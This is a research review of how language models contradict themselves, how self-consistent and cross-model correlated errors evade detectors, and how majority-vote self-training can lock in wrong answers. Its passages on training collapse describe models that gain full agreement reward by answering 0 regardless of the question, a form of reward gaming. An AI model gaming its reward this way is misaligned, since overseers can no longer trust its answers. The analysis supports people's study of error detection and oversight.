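| Conditional fallacies (such as concluding that it rained because the ground is wet) | 8 | 1 |
| Propositional logic | 7 | 0 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some", "none") | 4 | 40 |
| Syllogisms | 3 | 3 |
| De Morgan's laws (such as "not both" means "at least one is not") | 0 | 0 |
| Inferences with several steps | 0 | 0 |
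| Total | 47 | 47 |

With reasoning off, more than half of the failures involved nested negation. High reasoning nearly eliminated those, but the total stayed the same because failures involving quantifiers replaced them and now made up 85%.

The new failures came from excessive caution. On the 250 questions about quantifiers, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" 119 times, always wrongly. In at least 35 of the 40 families, it contradicted itself by giving a definite answer to one version and calling another undeterminable. Given how the "cannot be determined" answers were spread across the versions, at most five families could have received that answer on all five versions, which would be wrong but consistent.

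The results don't show that contradictions became more concentrated as models grew stronger. Gu and Chen report results by category only for GPT-5.4, but they compare it with the weaker GPT-5.4-mini by type of rewording. With reasoning off, failures on contrapositives fell from 27.6% in GPT-5.4-mini to 6.2% in GPT-5.4, and failures on double negations fell from 15.4% to 6.9%. Failures on passive sentences stayed at 1.3%. Failures therefore became less concentrated by type of rewording, because contrapositives, which caused the most failures in the weaker model, improved the most. They ran these tests in April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

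### Several related answers at once

Testing more related answers together catches more errors, but the results can look worse than they are. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 1,904 questions in 493 sets across six categories of formal and commonsense reasoning. Failures include accepting "if A then B" but rejecting its contrapositive, and accepting every link in a chain of reasoning but not the conclusion.

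GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the 18 models tested, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly, but only 46.7% of its sets were consistent. This gap is weak evidence of an unusual problem with consistency, because random mistakes would produce almost the same result. Sets average 3.9 questions, so if a set passes only when every answer is right, random mistakes would let 0.83^3.9 ≈ 48% of sets pass. If GPT-4.1's mistakes had been concentrated in a few sets, more sets would have passed.

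Even so, newer models did not always do better. Models stronger than any of the 18 have since appeared, so the ranking may have changed.

*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* examines chains of reasoning more directly. It reports that seven models denied conclusions that followed from premises they had accepted in separate conversations. They did this in 17–58% of cases, depending on the number of steps and the logical structure. GPT-4, now several generations old, was among the best, and remedies that included reminding it of the premises cut its failure rate from 18.7% to 9.1%.

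Software can also repair such contradictions, but the repair is little evidence that the answers are right. For *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 case files covering relations, timing, rules and incomplete information. For each file, a model had to classify five to eight statements as following from the facts, conflicting with them or unknown. A logic program then checked whether the model's answers and the facts could all be true together.

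When the program found a conflict, it identified the answers responsible and asked the model to revise them. This raised the share of consistent files from 56% to 94%, but accuracy on individual questions changed only slightly. The share of "unknown" answers stayed at 17–19%, so the models didn't become more consistent by giving that answer more often. The tests used open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, which newer models have overtaken.

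### More statements and longer chains

A model may contradict itself because it fails to identify which statements are compatible. *LogiConBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests 14 models on this skill with groups of two to five statements. In the easiest task, a model reads the statements, each marked true or false, and decides whether the marks contradict each other. Without examples to learn from, GPT-5 was right 90% of the time with two statements and 88% with five, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 74% to 64%.

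In a harder task, the model must list every way to label a set of statements true or false without contradiction. Two statements can be labeled in four ways, and five in 32. Even when given worked examples that included the reasoning, GPT-5 produced a perfect list only 41% of the time with two statements and 16% with five.

The experiments also tested the effects of subject matter and logical structure separately. When the chain of reasoning connecting the statements was short, GPT-5's average score on the listing task rose from 34% to 58%. Shorter statements gave no such improvement. Replacing the content with commonsense or counterfactual claims while keeping the logic the same also made little difference.

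For this kind of question, then, the number of logical steps matters more than the topic. GPT-5.4 scored perfectly on inferences with several steps, but those were short, fixed chains, whereas this task required searching through many combinations. Spotting a contradiction among given statements is also a different task from avoiding one across separate conversations. GPT-5 was the strongest OpenAI model in this comparison, and its successors may do better.

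### The same question in a different setting

Most of these studies keep the instructions constant, but in practice they vary. A company that builds a product on a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam tested four models on 120 pairs of related questions under six set-ups, which varied the system prompt and whether the model reasoned step by step. The models contradicted themselves about twice as often when the two questions in a pair came under different set-ups as when they came under the same one.

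Abductive questions, which ask for the best explanation of some facts, were the most prone to contradictions. Step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictions on deductive questions, where the conclusion follows with certainty, but increased them on abductive ones. This may be because several explanations can fit the same facts, so different lines of reasoning lead to different choices.

A tester who always uses the same instructions may therefore miss contradictions that users encounter, especially on questions that call for judgment. The effect may differ in newer models, since four models are too few to show how it changes as models get stronger.

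### Failing the easier question

Difficulty doesn't always predict where a model will fail. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called ConsisEval from pairs of questions, one strictly harder than the other, to find cases where a model solved the harder question but failed the easier one. GPT-4 had the highest consistency score, 92.2%, but it still failed some easy questions because it misread them or was distracted by irrelevant information. Stronger models were usually more consistent.

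Such a failure isn't strictly a contradiction, since both answers could be true if the questions are about different things. But it means a tester who looks only at hard questions will miss some of a model's mistakes.

GPT-4 is an old model, and researchers do not appear to have repeated this test on recent ones. The closest recent evidence is from Gu and Chen's logic benchmark. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 passed all 50 families that required several steps of inference but failed half of the families with nested negations, the type that includes the earlier question about cats.

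## Do the remaining errors become consistent ones?

A model can also contradict itself less because it repeats the same wrong answer. On short factual questions, repeated errors make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger, although the number of repeated errors has hardly changed. Experiments also show that one kind of training can turn contradictions into consistent errors. The evidence conflicts on whether errors become consistent on the hardest questions.

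### Counting the errors a model repeats

Tan and colleagues counted repeated and varying errors in nine open models from 2024. Five came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general trivia).

An error counted as self-consistent only if the model's default answer and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Llama-3.1-70B checked the default answers against the answer key, and the researchers excluded refusals. They drew the further samples at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At 0 it always picks the most likely word, and at 1 it samples words according to its own unadjusted probabilities.

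An automatic test compared the 16 answers in pairs and treated two as equivalent if each implied the other. This standard is strict because 16 answers form 120 pairs, and one misjudged pair could make a repeated error look inconsistent.

On both sets of questions, only the inconsistent errors became rarer as the models grew, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of those that remained. An invented example with 1,000 questions shows how that share can rise while their number stays the same:

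| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 300 | 800 |
| Usually right, but answers vary | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong, and answers vary | 400 | 50 |
| Same wrong answer every time | 100 | 100 |
| Share of errors that are self-consistent | 20% | 67% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 25% | 11% |

The large model makes no more repeated errors than the small one, but resampling misses two thirds of its errors, compared with one fifth of the small model's. A unanimous answer from the large model is still more trustworthy, because it is unanimously right far more often. The last row is relevant to deciding whether to believe a particular answer, and the row above it is relevant to finding the model's remaining mistakes.

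### Why agreement between samples can't reveal these errors

Many programs for detecting errors rely on disagreement between samples. One well-known measure of this disagreement is semantic entropy. The tester samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and calculates the entropy of the groups.

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy and three other kinds of detector on four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-12B. They built separate test sets for the two kinds of error, with equal numbers of wrong answers. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the four models and two sets of questions.

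| Detector | What it uses | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement between ten samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability | How likely the model found the words of its answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Self-assessment | The model's own view of whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe | A small network trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

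For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A score can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary, and the detector rates those as more suspicious than errors that don't vary. If all the self-consistent errors had an entropy of zero, a score of 0.46 would mean that about 8% of the right answers had varied.

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail this test because the researchers had selected errors on which the samples agreed. The other methods' results are more informative, since none of these methods compares samples and all still did worse on self-consistent errors. Models tend to assign high probability to these errors and to rate them as true.

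The probe did best, but it must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. When the researchers trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its scores on self-consistent errors fell to 0.69–0.79. This test is closer to what overseers face when they have answer keys for some subjects but not others.

### How many samples count as "every time"?

Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends on how the tester samples. If a model gives its usual wrong answer 95% of the time, a test that requires fifteen samples to agree will count about 46% (0.95¹⁵) of such errors as self-consistent. The share is 86% if the model gives that answer 99% of the time, and 3.5% if it gives it 80% of the time.

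Temperature matters just as much. If a single word decides the answer, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A model that gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 would then give the wrong one 94% of the time at 0.5. The chance that 15 samples all repeat the error would rise from 3.5% to 40%.

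The level or rising count of self-consistent errors may therefore include errors that still vary, but too rarely for 15 samples to show it. If larger models put more probability on their favourite answers, some errors would change from inconsistent to self-consistent without becoming completely stable. Testing with more samples could still detect many of them. An error with a flip rate of 1% would show some variation in about 87% of tests with 200 samples.

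### Wrong answer keys

Some self-consistent errors may be mistakes in the answer key rather than the model's. If the key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the correct answer is marked wrong every time. Improving the model cannot remove these cases, so they put a lower limit on the number of self-consistent errors.

Faulty answer keys can increase the number of apparent self-consistent errors as models improve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys. On those 20, a weak model that reliably knows the true answer to 60% of questions would appear to make about 12 self-consistent errors, while a strong model that knows 95% would appear to make 19. The strong model could therefore make seven fewer real self-consistent errors than the weak one and still have the same total.

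Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared the answers of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more than 12,000 questions, and found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. For six of these seven questions, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

But Bradley selected the questions where nearly every model agreed, and faulty answer keys should be most common among those. He notes that most questions in the test have one correct answer, and the key lists it. On the 160 questions that every model failed, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong option ranged from about 23%, roughly chance level, to 100%.

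Wrong answer keys probably explain only a small part of the self-consistent errors in SciQ and TriviaQA. If two good models both consistently gave the true answer to a question with a wrong key, they would seem to share a self-consistent error. But Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B. Unless Llama-3.1-70B often failed to give the true answer consistently on questions with wrong keys, those questions can't account for much more than a tenth of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

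This estimate comes from one pair of 2024 models that still made many real mistakes. The share due to faulty keys should grow as models improve, just as faulty rewordings accounted for more of the apparent contradictions in strong models. Researchers could settle the matter by correcting the keys and recounting the self-consistent errors. If larger models then made fewer of them, errors in the keys had obscured the improvement.

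Bradley also found repeated errors with a different cause. He took nine multiple-choice questions about short passages, removed the passages, and put each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. In at least one case, it kept choosing that option even after he removed the question and left only the options. A model without the information needed to answer a question may therefore still give the same answer almost every time, because of something in the wording of an option.

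### Errors that resemble human fallacies

Errors can become more predictable without becoming more frequent. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make the same logical mistakes as people. It used a psychological theory that people keep several possibilities in mind and drop some too early when new information arrives.

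For example, suppose someone is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, and you learn that she is quiet. Many people conclude that she is clever. This doesn't follow, because a tall, athletic person can be quiet too. The new fact matches the first possibility, so people forget the second.

The researchers used software based on the theory to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They set the problems in invented situations, such as an alchemist studying strange substances, and asked 38 models what followed, if anything. They measured each model's capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

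In more capable models, a larger share of the wrong answers matched the predicted fallacies. The rank correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.03), meaning a correlation this strong would appear about 3% of the time if there were no real link. The relationship is moderate, and capability leaves most of the differences between models unexplained. The researchers found a similar link with estimated training compute for 19 of the models.

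The share rose, but the researchers found no significant trend in the number of fallacies. Models answered 41% of these problems correctly on average, and accuracy had almost no correlation with capability. The study therefore suggests a change in the kind of mistake rather than an increase in mistakes, though Richardson and colleagues don't claim that greater capability causes the change.

The study also doesn't measure whether a model repeats the same fallacy when asked again, but it shows that another consistency check can expose many of them. The order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them, so a model should reach the same conclusion in either order. With the order reversed, 46% of the fallacies in a 2025 version of GPT-4o became correct answers, as did 68% of those in GPT-4.5. Some answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, but the effect of reversing the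 order was statistically significant for most of the 38 models.

### How a model might learn a stable error

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from later training on example answers. They didn't test either explanation.

The first can happen because a language model learns to predict text. If 80% of the texts that answer a question give the same wrong answer, a model that predicts them perfectly will assign that answer a probability of 80%. At a temperature of 0.5, it would give the wrong answer 94% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. A small model that has learned neither answer might give a different one on each attempt. Increasing the model's size would then replace varied errors with a consistent one.

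If this happens, some questions may not follow the sequence suggested earlier, in which a model goes from a fixed wrong answer, to varying answers, to the right one. The fixed wrong answer may instead come after the varying ones. To find out, researchers would need to track the answers to individual questions from one model size to the next.

Fallacies could spread in a similar way. Richardson and colleagues mention that stronger models may have learned from more examples of flawed human reasoning, or that training on people's ratings may have made models reason more alike.

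### Rewarding the majority answer

Developers can also train a model to agree with itself. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a way to do this without an answer key. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer serves as the correct one. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Training then makes the rewarded answer more likely.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this does to a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be a setting that limits how far training can move the model. If training followed the reward as far as β allows, the new probability would be

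p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). In practice, each training step makes only part of this change. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes, its probability approaches 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. Both results hold whether or not the majority answer is right.

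Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 30%. If each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer, after five rounds the model gives the wrong answer about 96% of the time and the right one about 2%. The flip rate has fallen from 60% to 4%, which looks like great progress to anyone who doesn't know the right answer.

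Taking more votes doesn't help when the model is usually wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, with two possible answers, the majority of a very large sample is wrong whenever the model is right less than half the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, a single vote is wrong 60% of the time, but the majority of 31 votes is wrong about 87% of the time.

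Wrong majorities are also much more common on hard questions, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If a developer trained a model this way, contradictions would most often turn into stable errors on those questions.

### What happened to accuracy

In experiments, accuracy usually rose at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem, and tested it on other competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the answer key.

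On the third and largest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun to end its responses with nearly the same answer regardless of the question. If a model gives the same answer every time, its answers all match, so it earns the maximum reward without solving the problems.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also worked out the right result for a question about a spinning wheel, then answered 0. Both answers earned full marks for agreement.

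Resampling would not detect the errors in these answers, but comparing each answer with the reasoning above it would reveal the error immediately. *Co-rewarding* (2025) similarly reports that this kind of collapse leaves the reasoning mostly intact and hardly affects performance on other tasks. The collapse is also easy for overseers to notice, because the model answers 0 to everything.

The more worrying case is a model that improves overall while settling on particular wrong answers. He et al. deliberately produced such a model by choosing 32 mathematics problems on which the majority answer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base was almost always wrong and rewarding the model for agreeing with itself. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on every training problem, and the model's agreement with itself was still rising. Yet the model became more accurate on two other sets of competition problems.

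The model contradicted itself less often on the 32 problems because it settled on wrong answers, which makes this the clearest example of conversion. A tester who looked only at the model's scores elsewhere would have seen an improvement.

He and colleagues saw no general collapse when they trained on 128 problems or fewer, but training on 512 or more always ended in one. The most stable of the many settings they tried lasted about 1,000 steps.

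### Can training on wrong majorities fix errors?

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that looking at one question at a time is too pessimistic. A training step combines the results from many questions and changes parameters they all share. In the models they measured, a question's own label caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The effects of wrong labels largely cancel out if they push the model in unrelated directions, while correct labels push it in a common direction.

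They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with 256 problems per step and tested it on MATH-500, the set of competition problems used in the paraphrase study. At the start, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After 20 steps, 13 of those 66 majority answers had become right, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would explain. Only about 4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong.

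So this training, which uses no answer key, can correct some stable errors, at least on problems the model doesn't train on. But it mostly makes the model more consistent. Across all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 24 percentage points, while the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%. The most common answer was therefore still wrong on nearly as many problems as before. Training with an answer key raised the most common answer's accuracy to 84.5%.

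The argument also depends on the errors being unrelated. To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the rewards derived from the answer key. Training still pointed in the right direction when they reversed 20% at random, but it lost most of its agreement with the correct direction when they chose the same share by a rule based on response length. At 31%, training pointed slightly the wrong way.

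They therefore expect the method to fail when many errors share a source, such as a widespread misconception, or when a model trains on the same problems repeatedly. In the experiment with 32 problems, the model saw the same problems at every step. A blind spot is most likely to form when errors share a source.

These experiments used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the run by Wilson and colleagues was short. They show that rewarding agreement can produce stable errors, but they don't establish that it explains the errors of commercial models. It probably doesn't explain the results of Tan and colleagues either, because their models came out before the 2025 work on this method, although researchers had already used majority answers as training examples.

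Developers have proposed safeguards, such as intervening when the right answer begins to disappear from the votes. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Reconciling two results about scatter

Tan and colleagues found that errors become more consistent as models grow, whereas Hägele and colleagues concluded that larger models' errors are often more scattered. The two studies agree on easier questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions in MMLU, so both studies found that scatter makes up a shrinking share of the error. SciQ and TriviaQA are probably closer to the easy end too, since most of their questions ask for a single fact.

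The disagreement concerns the hardest questions, where error-incoherence stayed level or rose. Tan and colleagues didn't separate their questions by difficulty, so they may have missed a similar trend. The two measures can also move in opposite directions on the same answers because they count different things.

Tan and colleagues looked only at questions where the model's default answer was wrong. If a model usually gets a question right but occasionally slips, they recorded no error. Hägele and colleagues counted every slip, and all of it as variance. Take ten invented multiple-choice questions:

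| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time | 2 questions | 2 questions |
| One wrong answer 80% of the time, right 20% | 5 questions | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0 | 8 questions |
| Right every time | 3 questions | 0 |
| Self-consistent share of errors, by the method of Tan and colleagues | 2/7 ≈ 29% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Error-incoherence | 1/6 ≈ 17% | 1.6/3.6 ≈ 44% |

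The large model's errors have become entirely consistent by one method, but by the other, the share of its error that comes from scatter has more than doubled. Both results are correct because the model no longer has any questions on which it usually gives a wrong answer and sometimes the right one, but there are eight that it usually gets right and sometimes answers incorrectly.

Faulty answer keys affect the second measure too. Hägele and colleagues assume the keys contain no errors, so when a model reliably gives the true answer to a question with a wrong key, their method counts this as bias. As the model makes fewer real mistakes, these wrongly marked answers would make up more of the remaining error and lower error-incoherence, so faulty keys can't easily explain why error-incoherence rose on the hardest questions.

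Researchers could compare the two findings directly using the answers that Hägele and colleagues collected from the Qwen3 models and have released. They could count the questions in each difficulty group on which a model gave the same wrong answer every time, and check whether that number falls as model size increases. They could then follow each question from one size to the next to see, among the errors that stopped varying, how many became right answers and how many became consistent errors.

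## Can a second model expose an error that the first repeats?

A tester can look for errors that a model repeats by asking a second model the same questions and checking where the answers differ. This misses any errors the two models share. In one study of short factual answers, two models rarely made the same error. On multiple-choice tests, however, when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong option, and more accurate models do so more often. These findings differ partly because researchers counted different things. Even so, comparing two strong models probably misses a larger share of their errors than comparing two weak ones.

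### Errors that a second model doesn't repeat

The best evidence for independence is Tan and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. This figure depends on both how often Llama was wrong and how often its errors matched Qwen's. For example, if Llama had consistently given a wrong answer to 20% of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong, almost half of its wrong answers (9.6/20) would have matched Qwen's. An error also counted as shared only if Llama repeated it in every sample. If Llama gave Qwen's wrong answer 15 times out of 16, the error didn't count, although a tester who asked Llama once would probably have seen the two models agree.

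Tan and colleagues used this independence to improve their best error detector, the probe that reads a model's internal activity. They showed the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's internal activity, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. On self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when they trained and tested on the same set of questions, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they used different sets.

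But much of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, where its own probe scored 0.825.

| Second model | Same family? | Second probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 0.874 | 0.879 |

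Switching to another model family added about 0.01, while switching to a much larger model added about 0.03. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave no weight to the smaller model's probe. People overseeing the strongest available model have no larger one to use, though even the 3-billion-parameter models helped a little.

### How often do two models choose the same wrong option?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. The Helm leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The other, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

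When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

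A second model can also expose an error by answering correctly, so a tester who wants to catch one model's errors needs a figure that includes questions only one model misses. Kim and colleagues separately report that when at least one of two models errs on Helm, both give the same wrong answer 24% of the time on average. In 100 such questions, the models share a wrong answer on 24, which is 60% of the questions both miss, so both miss 40. If they are equally accurate, each also misses half of the other 60, for a total of 70 errors. Comparing their answers therefore fails to expose 24 of each model's 70 errors, or 34%.

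The table shows the same calculation for accurate and inaccurate pairs from different companies, using the researchers' statistical model of the Helm results. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average accuracy.

| Accuracy of both models | Same wrong answer when both err | When at least one errs | When a particular one errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 52% | 23% | 32% |
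| Average | 60% | 24% | 34% |
| High | 74% | 32% | 45% |

On Helm, comparing two accurate models would miss nearly half of each model's errors, compared with about a third for two inaccurate models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the share missed would rise only from 31% for inaccurate models to 33% for accurate ones.

### Are the models more alike, or only the questions they miss?

Two models can agree on more of their errors without becoming more similar. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. On 100 of them, every model that errs chooses the same tempting wrong option. On the 900 ordinary questions, a model that errs chooses a wrong option at random. Two weak models each miss half of each kind. Two strong models each miss only 5% of the ordinary questions but half of the tempting ones. In both pairs, whether one model errs on a question has no effect on whether the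 other does.

| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each model | 500 | 95 |
| Questions both miss | 250 | 27 |
| Same wrong answer | 100 | 26 |
| Matches among the questions both miss | 40% | 94% |
| Matches among one model's errors | 20% | 27% |

The strong models share far fewer errors than the weaker ones, and they behave no more alike on any one question. Their remaining errors are concentrated on the tempting questions, where a second model is least useful for exposing them.

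Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to the right one, and that their measure doesn't allow for this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a possible correction by comparing a pair's agreement with how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question. If the pair agrees no more often than the others do, both models probably chose the same wrong answer because it looks plausible. Any agreement beyond that must come from something the two models have in common.

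### Similarity beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that answers drawn from the two models match. For each question, the researchers multiply the probabilities that the models give to each option and add up the products, and then they average over all the questions. Chance agreement on questions with k options is

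a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Two models that each give it 80% on questions with four options would agree by chance 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

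Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both of their tests, including in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. CAPA between the basic versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04, but it was 0.17 between the versions trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar training examples.

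The researchers also sorted the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was nearly the same at every level of difficulty and rose only slightly on the hardest questions. This suggests that a second model is almost as independent on hard questions as on easier ones, though hard questions will still produce more shared errors because models make more errors on them. However, the researchers averaged over models of all abilities, so the strongest models could still be unusually similar on hard questions.

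Another weakness of CAPA is its assumption that each model's correct answers are spread over the questions at random. Suppose two models get every easy question right and every hard question wrong, picking among the wrong options at random. If half of the questions are hard and each has four options, the models agree on 66.7% of them, while the chance level under CAPA's assumption is 33.3%. Their CAPA is therefore 0.5, even though their wrong answers match only as often as random picks would.

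### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Newer models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on Helm. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and two failing models choosing at random among three wrong options would average 67%. Some shared failures also came from the questions themselves. Several of the hardest questions asked about a document the models hadn't received, and another depended on a recent court ruling.

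A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and was well above their average accuracy of 75%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The vote did worse than the best model partly because weak models had as many votes as strong ones. But shared errors clearly limited it too, since a majority of 15 models with an accuracy of 75% would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent.

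The researchers also point out that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

### Forecasting errors and the outcomes behind them

Different models' errors appear to be most strongly correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already resolved. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.77 on average, and Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

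But part of this correlation comes from the outcomes. A forecaster's error is p − o, the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so every forecaster's error on a question contains the same o. If two people forecast the same fair coin tosses by independently picking 40% or 60% at random, their forecasts are uncorrelated, but their errors correlate at 0.25/0.26 ≈ 0.96, because the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts add only 0.01.

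Spiro's published scores give a rough estimate of how much unpredictable outcomes contribute to the correlation between models' errors. The variance of a model's errors is its Brier score (here, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) minus the square of its average error. This variance is 0.169 for GPT-4o, 0.156 for Claude and 0.162 for Gemini. The Metaculus community was much more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084. If all of that came from uncertainty nobody could have removed, the outcomes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.084/0.162 ≈ 0.52. Unpredictable outcomes could therefore account for up to two thirds of the reported 0.77.

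Subtracting this shared part leaves errors that correlate at about 0.5. Some of the remaining correlation comes from missing information rather than bad judgment, because the models saw only each question's title and background, while the community could follow the news. The estimate also assumes that the models knew nothing about the outcomes that the community didn't. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably breaking this assumption because the models had likely seen the answers in training, but the correlation stayed about the same without them.

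A tester can compare two models' forecasts without knowing the outcomes, because subtracting one model's error from the other's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. Spiro's figures imply that two models typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points (a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large gaps). These models are now old, but their forecasts differed enough that comparing them would have exposed many errors.

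A second model would not have exposed a tendency that all the models shared. Each overestimated how often events happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A negation check, which compares a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite, might reveal this if the model overestimates both.

### Which second model should a tester choose?

Answer format partly explains why Tan and colleagues found low overlap while multiple-choice tests give higher figures. Two models that guess independently will seldom name the same wrong person, but when both guess wrong on a question with four options, they will pick the same answer a third of the time.

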